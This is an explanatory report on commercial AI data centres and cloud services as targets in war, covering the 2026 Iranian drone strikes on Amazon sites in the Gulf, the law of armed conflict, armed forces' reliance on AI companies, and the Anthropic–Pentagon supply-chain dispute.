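# Commercial AI infrastructure as a target in war and crisis

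## What is commercial AI infrastructure, and which rules apply to it in war?

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, the first documented time, according to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), that anyone had deliberately attacked such facilities in a military operation. (UNIDIR is the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.)

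Commercial AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, chips, networks and power supply that private companies use to train and run AI models. Banks, hospitals, delivery firms and some armies depend on it. The British defence think tank RUSI points out in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, runs on the public cloud, and that Amazon hosts Maven, an AI system the US military uses to find and rank targets.

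These systems are strategically important, but the arrangements that states make for their own military systems do not cover them. A commercial data centre has a fence and a service contract, but not the guards, chain of command or recognisable military role of an army command post. Its owners' rules and plans cover fires, floods and hackers, and UNIDIR observes that the companies never thought of these sites as needing defence against military attack. The law of armed conflict (the rules on how war may be fought, also called international humanitarian law) applies to them as it does to any building in a war. However, its drafters did not have shared computing in mind, and applying it takes some knowledge of how the computing works.

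### Data centres, training and running

A data centre is a facility that mainly houses equipment that "processes, stores and transmits digital information" (definition used by Leeds Beckett University, 2026). *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, a legal commentary on the strikes by Moffet and Travers, counts more than 12,000 data centres worldwide, 45% of them in the United States. Most do routine work such as clearing payments and keeping patient records.

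AI adds two kinds of work, training models and running them. Training a model means passing huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers that determine its output. For a leading model, this occupies large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a set of files. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading those files onto chips and sending the model questions or data. Each request uses far less computing than training did, but requests continue for as long as the model is in use, and copies of the model can run in many places.

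A company can train a model wherever it has enough chips and electricity. An army that wants answers within moments has a reason to run the model close by to reduce latency, the time data takes to travel. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt infer that any military use of the Gulf sites would more likely have involved running AI than storing files. US rules also require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises otherwise. However, no public information shows that any armed force used those buildings.

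The Intercept (2026) reported that Anthropic built its Claude models partly on 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana. American forces reportedly used Claude in the air campaign against Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer visiting at Harvard, told the outlet that whether the site is legally comparable to a bomb factory depends on what it is doing when the bomb lands. It could be a lawful target if engineers there are still refining a model for use in military operations, but not merely because the model was trained there in the past.

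### Regions, zones and shared machines

Most data centre users rent computing power from a cloud provider, a company that serves many customers at once from its data centres. The largest providers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, are American.

Providers divide the world into regions. AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a region as a physical location containing several availability zones, each made up of one or more separate data centres with their own backup power and networking. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* lists 123 zones in 39 regions for AWS alone. A customer chooses a region, usually one near its users or one that satisfies a legal requirement, and can spread its work over two or more zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running. However, AWS keeps regions isolated from each other and, according to its *Regions and Zones*, does not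 automatically copy a customer's resources from one to another.

This design is sensible protection against accidents, which tend to affect one building at a time. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the March strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates region at once. Amazon advised customers to move their operations to unaffected regions. That is reasonable advice for a games company, but much harder to follow for a bank or ministry that has to keep its data in the country.

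Customers of a data centre share machines, an arrangement usually called shared tenancy or multi-tenancy. Software splits one physical server into several virtual ones, each of which looks to its user like a separate computer, and the provider can move a workload (a computing task that a customer runs) between machines as demand changes. Sharing keeps prices down, but it also means that a person standing outside a data centre, or studying satellite pictures of it, cannot tell whose work is running inside. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, a paper for the ICT4Peace foundation, calls this opacity an operational feature and a legal complication. Even the provider may not know much about its customers' work. The Intercept reported that Google executives worried internally that they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud.

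Some military work has its own premises. Microsoft runs cloud regions that only the US Defense Department may use, and Amazon has similar ones. Google says that the Pentagon uses both its general public cloud and closed networks with no connection to the internet, depending on how sensitive the data is. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) is therefore too sweeping when it says that the Pentagon's cloud programme runs on "the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps". The same companies serve military and civilian customers, but only part of the military work shares buildings with civilian work. The armed forces and the companies keep the details secret, so an enemy would find it hard to tell shared sites from purely military ones.

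A building's location also does not reveal who benefits from it. Just Security recounts that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, reportedly used Microsoft servers in the Netherlands to store intelligence, including intercepted Palestinian phone calls, and to run an OpenAI language model, until Microsoft cut off its access in late 2025. If an enemy of Israel had concluded that those servers were helping Israeli forces to fight and wanted to stop them by force, it would have had to attack an American company's property in the Netherlands, which was not a party to the war. UNIDIR warns that a state at war may feel driven to strike far from the fighting, and in neutral countries, because its enemy's computing is located there.

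### Two bodies of law

International law deals with force in two separate parts. The first, *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may resort to force at all. The UN Charter forbids states to attack one another or threaten to, except in self-defence or in action that the Security Council has decided on. The second, *jus in bello* or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight once a conflict exists, whoever started it and for whatever reason. *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, an explainer by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the practical reason for keeping the two parts separate. Each side in a war claims to be the victim of aggression, so no one would apply the protections of *jus in bello* if they depended on who was in the right.

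The events of 1 March raise two separate legal questions, whether Iran was entitled to use force against the Emirates and whether the data centres were lawful targets. The answer to one doesn't settle the other, because a state fighting in self-defence can still commit a crime by bombing a civilian facility, and an aggressor can still hit a lawful target. The same rules on targets bound the American and Israeli forces, which had started the war the day before and, according to Moffet and Travers, bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. The law of armed conflict begins to apply between two states when one uses armed force against the other. According to Just Security's analysis, Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain itself started an armed conflict with each of them. Sabotage that stays below that threshold falls under other law.

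Under the law of armed conflict, every object is either a military objective or a civilian object, and only military objectives may be attacked. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines military objectives, roughly, as objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the Protocol, but the customary versions of its main targeting rules still bind them.

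The law has no third category between military objectives and civilian objects. People often describe data centres as "dual-use", meaning that they serve military and civilian users at the same time. The description is accurate enough, but the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) calls the concept misleading because it has no formal standing in the law. A facility that meets the definition of a military objective is one even if hospitals also store records there. The attacker must consider the effect on those hospitals when weighing the expected civilian harm. Because the definition depends on circumstances at the time, a building's status can change when a customer moves its work in or out.

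A commercial data centre is a civilian object by default. On the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat it as civilian. The US Department of Defense added a similar duty to its Law of War Manual in 2023, requiring commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. A particular facility must be serving the military, or be going to, before it can qualify as a military objective, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building one. Governments disagree on whether the data inside is itself an "object" with its own protection, and UNIDIR's (2026) survey of how states apply the law to cyber operations includes both restrictive and expansive national readings.

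### Rules of engagement and crisis coordination

The law leaves armies a good deal of discretion, which governments narrow with rules of engagement, the orders a state gives its own forces on when and how they may use force. *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) explains that these rules may be stricter than the law but never looser. Some countries treat them as binding commands and others as guidance. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US Army handbook for military lawyers, lists several reasons for adding restrictions that the law does not require, including world opinion and the risk of unwanted escalation. Both would be fairly strong reasons to restrict attacks on a data centre that holds other countries' banking records. Because rules of engagement are orders, a government can loosen them quickly, up to the legal limit. On 2 March 2026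 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly complained of "stupid rules of engagement".

No state is known to have published criteria for when its forces may strike a commercial data centre, but such criteria may well exist in secret. The American standing rules of engagement are classified secret, apart from some general parts, and Cole and colleagues found that almost everyone who reviewed their drafts thought real rules of engagement must be classified. Under the unclassified American definitions, "national self-defense" can, in certain circumstances, extend to protecting US commercial assets. American forces could therefore presumably be ordered to defend an American company's data centre abroad, but the definition doesn't indicate when they would attack a data centre belonging to someone else.

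Iran has come closest to announcing a criterion for targeting. On 31 March its Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and said it would treat American technology and AI firms as legitimate targets because they were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). This was a threat, and it is a bad criterion because it identifies targets by company, while the legal test depends on what a building is being used for.

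States and companies also have no agreed rules on what commercial AI may do in a conflict. For example, they have not agreed which military tasks a company may sell its models for, or whether it may withdraw them during a war. An army that picks its targets with a rented model remains fully bound by the law of armed conflict. The company's side of the arrangement depends mostly on contracts and on usage policies that the company writes and can change. OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge against weapons and certain surveillance uses in February 2025, as Buzatu recounts. Microsoft likewise decided on its own to cut off Unit 8200.

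Some proposals aim to change this. In April 2026 UNIDIR described a voluntary framework for responsible industry behaviour that it was developing with the UN human rights office. Buzatu wants a process modelled on the Montreux Document, the 2008 text in which states set out how existing law applies to private military contractors. Neither would create new binding law, but an agreed interpretation of existing law would still be an improvement, since there is none now.

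Crisis coordination is the set of agreed contacts, notices and procedures by which states and companies handle a dangerous incident together. Unlike rules of engagement, which a state can write alone and in secret, it only works if others know about it. If a large data centre goes offline during a tense week between two governments, the provider's engineers will probably notice first, without knowing why. The host state controls the airspace and the fire brigade. The owner's home government may have forces nearby and be considering retaliation, while customers in a dozen countries want to know whether to move their work. Someone has to establish who caused the outage, if anyone did, before a government acts on a wrong guess. Crisis coordination settles beforehand who calls whom and what each of them must disclose.

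Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London who co-wrote a study of globally critical infrastructure, told Kahn that in his many conversations with senior officials he had found "basically no one" thinking about such risks systematically. The public record from March 2026 fits his account. Amazon announced on its service dashboard that two of its sites had been "directly struck", Fortune (2026) reported. It told customers to back up their data and declined to comment on Iran's claim that the centres supported enemy forces. Amazon and the governments involved may have been in close contact privately, but if they were following an agreed procedure, none of them has made it public.

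## How do armed forces depend on commercial AI and cloud companies?

The US military rents cloud computing from four American companies, and until the spring of 2026 it relied on one model, Anthropic's Claude, for AI work on its classified networks. The Israeli military has stored intelligence on Microsoft's servers, and Ukraine uses the public cloud for part of its military operations. All three could keep fighting if a supplier left, but the Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude and was at war for most of that time.

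### What the Pentagon rents

The main American contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). The Defense Department announced the award in December 2022, although Just Security dates it to 2023. Military offices can use the contract to order computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle at every classification level. Total orders are capped at $9 billion, but this limit is a poor measure of actual use.

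The department buys AI models separately. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It was already using Claude, which the military began using in 2024 according to a court order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Intelligence analysts used Claude through the targeting system Maven, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), also relaying the BBC, says they used it to sort satellite images and drone footage, help identify possible targets, and support research. Scientific American stresses that Claude summarises information and "can't pull a trigger". A summary of what is at a location can still lead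 an officer to order a strike on it.

*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites CBS News as reporting that the Pentagon continued to use Claude in operations in the war with Iran after President Trump had ordered agencies to phase it out. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Nobody has published an estimate of how much Claude contributed to that speed.

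Maven depended on Palantir, an American data-analysis firm, for its software, on Anthropic for its model, Claude, and on Amazon for hosting. Just Security presumes that Claude ran on Amazon data centres during the war, though no public source identifies which ones. A failure at any of the three companies could have slowed the analysts.

### Israel, Ukraine, Russia and China

Israel's government buys cloud services from Amazon and Google under a contract called Project Nimbus. According to The Intercept, the contract covers civilian agencies, the Ministry of Defense and state-owned weapons companies. Just Security quotes an assessment that the AI capabilities of commercial clouds gave Israeli forces "significant operational effectiveness" compared with the government's own capabilities.

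In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets revealed that Israel's Unit 8200 kept intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Because Microsoft does not read its customers' files, it reviewed its own business records, and found evidence that supported parts of the reporting. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts, including cybersecurity work. Unit 8200 had reportedly moved its data out of the Netherlands weeks before the announcement.

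Ukraine moved data to commercial clouds partly for safety. A week before the Russian invasion of February 2022, its parliament changed the law to let state bodies keep data in foreign clouds. Amazon then helped ministries, universities and banks copy their records to data centres abroad, where Russia could not strike them without widening the war. This also made Ukraine dependent on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. In March 2025, when the United States suspended intelligence support, the American firm Maxar cut off Ukrainian users' access to satellite images that the US government paid for.

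Little public information is available on Russia. Amazon and Microsoft stopped taking new Russian customers in March 2022, so Russian forces presumably use state systems and domestic companies.

State-owned defence groups were still leading suppliers of AI to China's army in 2023 and 2024, but many younger private companies also won contracts. This finding comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which reviewed almost 3,000 AI-related contract notices from those years. The notices cover only what the army chose to publish, and they don't show which data centres run the AI.

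### Which tasks need a nearby data centre?

Data storage and model training rarely need to be near the fighting. An archive of satellite photographs is about as useful in Virginia as in Dubai, and much harder for Iran to bomb. The American rule that contractors must keep military data in the United States or on military premises therefore hinders US forces little. Just Security doubts that officials would readily grant exceptions for classified data outside a base. The rule applies only to Pentagon contractors. Another country's army may well store its files in a local commercial building, and may have to if its own law requires government data to stay in the country.

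Delay starts to matter when a model is running, though less than people often assume. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Virginia is roughly 11,000 kilometres from the Gulf, so a signal needs at least 55 milliseconds each way, or 110 for the round trip. Cables don't follow the shortest route, so the actual round trip takes closer to 200 milliseconds. A language model that summarises intelligence reports takes several seconds to write its answer, so an analyst would hardly notice the added delay.

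A weapon that has to react in a few hundredths of a second can't wait for a reply from a data centre in Virginia. Relying on one 50 kilometres away isn't safe either, because an enemy may jam the link. Armies put the computing for such tasks in the vehicle or aircraft itself, which engineers call edge computing. The Intercept notes that Google also sells small modular data centres for use near bases and battlefields.

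A large commercial data centre in the region is most useful for tasks between these extremes. If many drones send video at once, moving all of it across an ocean may take more network capacity than the army has. Analysts may want results within a second or two, or fear that someone will cut the undersea cables. These needs are real but fairly narrow, and no public evidence shows that the Gulf sites Iran struck were meeting them. Much of the commercial computing that matters most to a war can be done thousands of kilometres away.

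### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed four leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to lift its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which can choose a target and fire without a person confirming it.

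After talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a label governments normally apply to firms with ties to a foreign adversary. His announcement, quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" but said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers later pointed to the contradiction between banning a product as a danger and requiring its maker to keep supplying it, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

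The Pentagon invoked two laws, and Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it had to challenge them in separate courts. It has won in one court and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and ruled against the government in August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that she found "unlawful retaliation" and no meaningful threat to national security from the company's products. The ruling doesn't oblige the military to use Claude. According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms but may not order agencies and contractors to avoid the supplier for refusing to change them.

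The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the second designation. In April it declined to suspend the designation because it was reluctant to take over "judicial management" of military AI purchases "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that the limits built into Claude and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon enough reason to doubt that forces could rely on Claude, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law on supply-chain risk does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

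Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A bipartisan group of 17 former US officials backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. The request was still pending in mid-November, with one designation void and the other still in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

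Meanwhile, the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May with seven other AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* (2026). In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that, whatever one thought of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model".

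Michael also said that Maven had switched "months ago". According to 吳, the BBC's sources said Claude was in use until early October, including for operations against Iran. The accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the remaining 10% may have included some Iran work outside Maven. In both accounts, the Pentagon missed its own deadline at the end of August.

Seven months was still faster than some people in the industry had expected. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Users also have to learn how the new model fails, since each model fails in its own ways, as Scientific American points out. Michael, who was in charge of the switch and had every reason to call it a success, said that troops on Maven liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster.

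### Can a supplier's terms replace public rules?

In its strongest argument, the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Congress, the courts and voters have some hold over the armed forces, but much less over a company's usage policy. An army also can't easily plan a campaign around a tool whose owner might add conditions halfway through. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

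Anthropic replies that its models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which could endanger American troops as well as civilians, and that mass surveillance could violate citizens' rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the exclusions covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it. The Pentagon wanted to allow "all lawful purposes", a standard that is looser than it sounds because no treaty specifically bans fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite its own directive on them. Where no law restricts a use, the standard leaves the decision to the military.

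Some of the judges' concerns had little to do with Anthropic's terms and would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

Suppliers can enforce their terms quickly. Microsoft took seven weeks to cut off some of its services to Unit 8200, faster than any legislature or international court acts. But suppliers' terms have serious weaknesses as a substitute for public rules.

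Suppliers often don't know what their customers are doing, so they can hardly enforce rules against particular uses. Microsoft acted only after journalists published the details. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

Armed forces can also switch suppliers. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the Anthropic dispute with the earlier one over Project Maven. Google agreed in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract after its employees protested. Other contractors took over, and Maven grew into the system that American forces used against Iran. Anthropic's two exclusions no longer restricted the Pentagon once it had replaced Claude.

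Some contracts prevent the supplier from suspending service. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Project Nimbus forbids Amazon and Google from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company also cannot cut off armed forces that have downloaded a model it published. In 2024, researchers at Chinese army institutes described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

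An enemy cannot reliably tell from a company's terms of use which data centres serve an army. Anthropic's exclusions never covered intelligence analysis, so its policy did not rule out Claude's use in a bombing campaign. After 27 February the public record was even more misleading, because the president had banned Claude but American forces were using it against Iran.

### Strategic weight without a military customer

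Large AI data centres would matter to governments even if no army rented space in them, partly because so few countries and companies have them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Companies owned 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. The data covered only a minority of the world's machines, so the shares are approximate, but the gap between the two countries is too wide to be explained by the missing data. A company that lost a site as large as Amazon's in Indiana could not quickly rent the same capacity elsewhere, because its competitors are using theirs.

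Ordinary cloud computing is nearly as concentrated. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held a little over 60% of the world market in late 2025. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted banks, government websites and messaging apps on several continents for much of a day. Physical damage lasts longer, and Just Security found that Amazon's service in the Emirates was still not back to normal eleven days after the Iranian strikes. A government that wants to put pressure on an enemy's economy may find data centres attractive targets for this disruption alone, whether or not attacking them is legal.

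Models with strong cyber abilities are a newer reason for this dependence. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attempt intrusions at about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. In May 2026, Bloomberg explained why a later Anthropic model, Mythos, was causing "global alarm". In July 2026, Mythos and one researcher found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that experts had been reviewing for two years. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

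A government with first access to such a model can find weaknesses in its rivals' systems, and repair its own, before others do. That gives rivals a motive to steal the model or interfere with the data centres that run it. Destroying one data centre would slow a search for software flaws, because fewer copies of the model could run at once. It would probably not destroy the model itself, since the files are easy to copy and the developer presumably keeps several sets.

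## Which data centres have been attacked, and what happened?

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck commercial data centres, and the United States and Israel reportedly did too. Some customers were back online the next morning, while others were still waiting in the autumn. Amazon and Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, both permanently lost some customers' data. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the strikes weakened an army.

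Much of the record is incomplete. Companies confirm damage but rarely say who was using the building, and armies announce strikes that no outsider has verified.

### Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain

The first public sign of the 1 March strikes was a notice about a local power problem, which Amazon posted at 5:19 pm Emirates time, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026). The company then explained that "objects" had struck the data centre at about 4:30 pm and started a fire, and that firefighters had shut off the power, as 404 Media reported. (RUSI puts the strikes before sunrise, probably because Amazon's dashboard uses Pacific time, in which 4:30 pm in Dubai is 4:30 am.)

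By Monday morning, two of the region's three availability zones were failing and Amazon's main storage and database services were returning errors, according to SC Media's *AWS UAE data center hit by fire after strike*. A zone in Bahrain went down the same day. Amazon confirmed that drones were responsible nearly 36 hours after its first notice, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Until then, its public notices had described a fire and a power cut without mentioning an attack. Drones had directly hit two buildings in the Emirates, and another had exploded near a building in Bahrain and damaged it.

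According to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, three large Emirati banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank) and two payment companies had significant outages. The ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem also stopped working. It recovered by moving its operations to other Amazon regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. It is less clear how long the banks' problems lasted. According to Christian, customers whose national rules required them to keep their data in the country could not legally move it as Careem did, and had to wait for repairs.

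Christian describes the disruption as regional and global, but every customer he names operates in the Gulf. Two days after the strikes, Chan (2026) called it localised and limited in *Iran's revenge*, which fits the public record better. The October 2025 fault in Amazon's Virginia region affected far more people but ended within a day. On 3 March most of Amazon's services in the Emirates were still offline, according to *AWS Outage* (2026), a log kept by Red Hat, an American software company that runs products on Amazon's cloud. The next day Amazon began sending its updates privately to affected customers, so there is little public record of the repairs after that.

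### Further damage and disputed claims

Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again later in March and in April, according to SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that crews were fighting a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack on 1 April, but did not name the company. One person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon's cloud operations had suffered damage, according to *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026).

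Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Financial Times placed the strike at the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's leading telecommunications company, which manages Amazon systems there. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* describes it as apparently the first confirmed strike under Iran's new threat against technology companies, but the ministry did not confirm that much. Amazon's statements suggest that Bahrain took further damage after 1 March, since the company reported one failed zone there in early March and damage across several in September.

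On 2 April the Revolutionary Guard said it had struck data centres belonging to Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Dubai's media office called the Oracle claim "fake news". A day later it confirmed that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building and injured nobody, according to W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. Nobody outside Iran has established whether the Guard was aiming at that building, but Morales's *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* treats an Iranian strike on an Oracle data centre as fact.

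On 3 April, the Guard threatened Stargate, a $30 billion OpenAI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). A ceasefire was in place by 9 April, and no strike on the site is known.

### What Amazon could not recover

By the end of April, Amazon had suspended billing in both regions and warned that repairs would take several months. Some workloads in the Emirates were still running normally, according to an Amazon statement in Tom's Hardware.

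On 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering some of the data. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that the company could not restore anything customers had stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in the Emirates zone that failed first. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". It was still trying to recover data from the other two Emirates zones, which means all three were affected, although early reports counted two.

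Amazon added that most customers had been able to resume work in other regions (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It has not disclosed how many customers lost data or how much they lost. Bahrain's government may have had a lot of data at risk. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that Amazon's publications suggest the country had moved about 85% of its government data to the Bahrain region since 2019. A ministry that kept copies abroad would have lost little, but Amazon has not said whether every ministry did.

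### Why Iran said it attacked

The Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the March strikes and gave Amazon's support for the US military as its reason. Iranian state television referred to "the role of these centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Intercept reports that the strikes were meant to highlight that role. RUSI reports that they were meant to identify it, which would mean the Guard did not know beforehand what the buildings were for.

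No public evidence shows that the three sites ran military workloads. When DefenseScoop asked Amazon whether they did and whether anyone had been hurt, a spokesperson referred the publication to the service dashboard. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that the buildings could have held contractors' less sensitive data, but not classified work. RUSI considers it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew of any American or Israeli military use of the sites.

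RUSI's other explanations are more convincing. The Gulf states have courted American technology companies in order to depend less on oil and gas, and a burning data centre damages their reputation as safe places to invest. The strikes also made people feel the effects of the war when their banking apps stopped working. The economic pressure had some effect. Pure DC, a British data-centre operator, paused all its investments in the region after damage to one of its own sites in the Emirates, according to SMEX. Amazon, however, says it is replacing what it lost.

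Iran also published lists of targets. On 11 March Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guard, named about 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, and called them "enemy technology infrastructure". Tasnim argued that Iran's legitimate targets were expanding as the conflict grew into an "infrastructure war". Morales writes that the threat came after an alleged attack on a bank in Tehran that killed several employees.

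The Guard's list of 31 March named 18 companies instead of sites. Besides the big cloud providers, it included Apple, Intel, Tesla and G42, an Emirati AI company. Tesla's inclusion makes it very unlikely that the list was a record of which companies hosted military workloads.

### The strikes in Tehran

American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. SMEX, which relies on civil society reports, says one was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. Such a link could matter a great deal legally, but these accounts do not establish what the computers were doing and give no figures for outages or casualties. The Tehran strikes have had much less attention than Amazon's losses, probably in part because no company was posting daily updates about them in English.

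### Russia's campaign against Ukrainian data centres

Most accounts date Russia's campaign from 23 September 2026, but *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, cites media reports that the campaign began in mid-September. On 23 September, a Russian strike damaged a Kyiv data centre that housed network equipment for the internet provider UTELS. The strike disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households and for Fex.net, a cloud service, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026).

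Two strikes later that week had very different results. On 25 September Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that contained a data centre of Datagroup, a telecommunications company. Datagroup reported damage but kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day they hit a data centre belonging to another company, Cosmonova, which had to shut down and took several television channels off the air with it. Both accounts come from Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). (Meduza is an independent Russian news outlet in exile.)

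By the end of September, Russia had damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres, as well as infrastructure belonging to the telephone companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). By 8 October, the strikes had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, some of them more than once, according to *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (Meduza, 2026).

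Russia's defence ministry justified the campaign on 26 September by claiming that the data centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". This could be true, since Ukraine runs part of its military operations on the public cloud, but the ministry offered no evidence about any particular building in the statements that Meduza quotes. The next day it published an image of a drone labelled "Digital detox" and added that this detox was mandatory. That looks more like a taunt aimed at Ukrainian internet users than an attempt to show that the strikes were militarily necessary.

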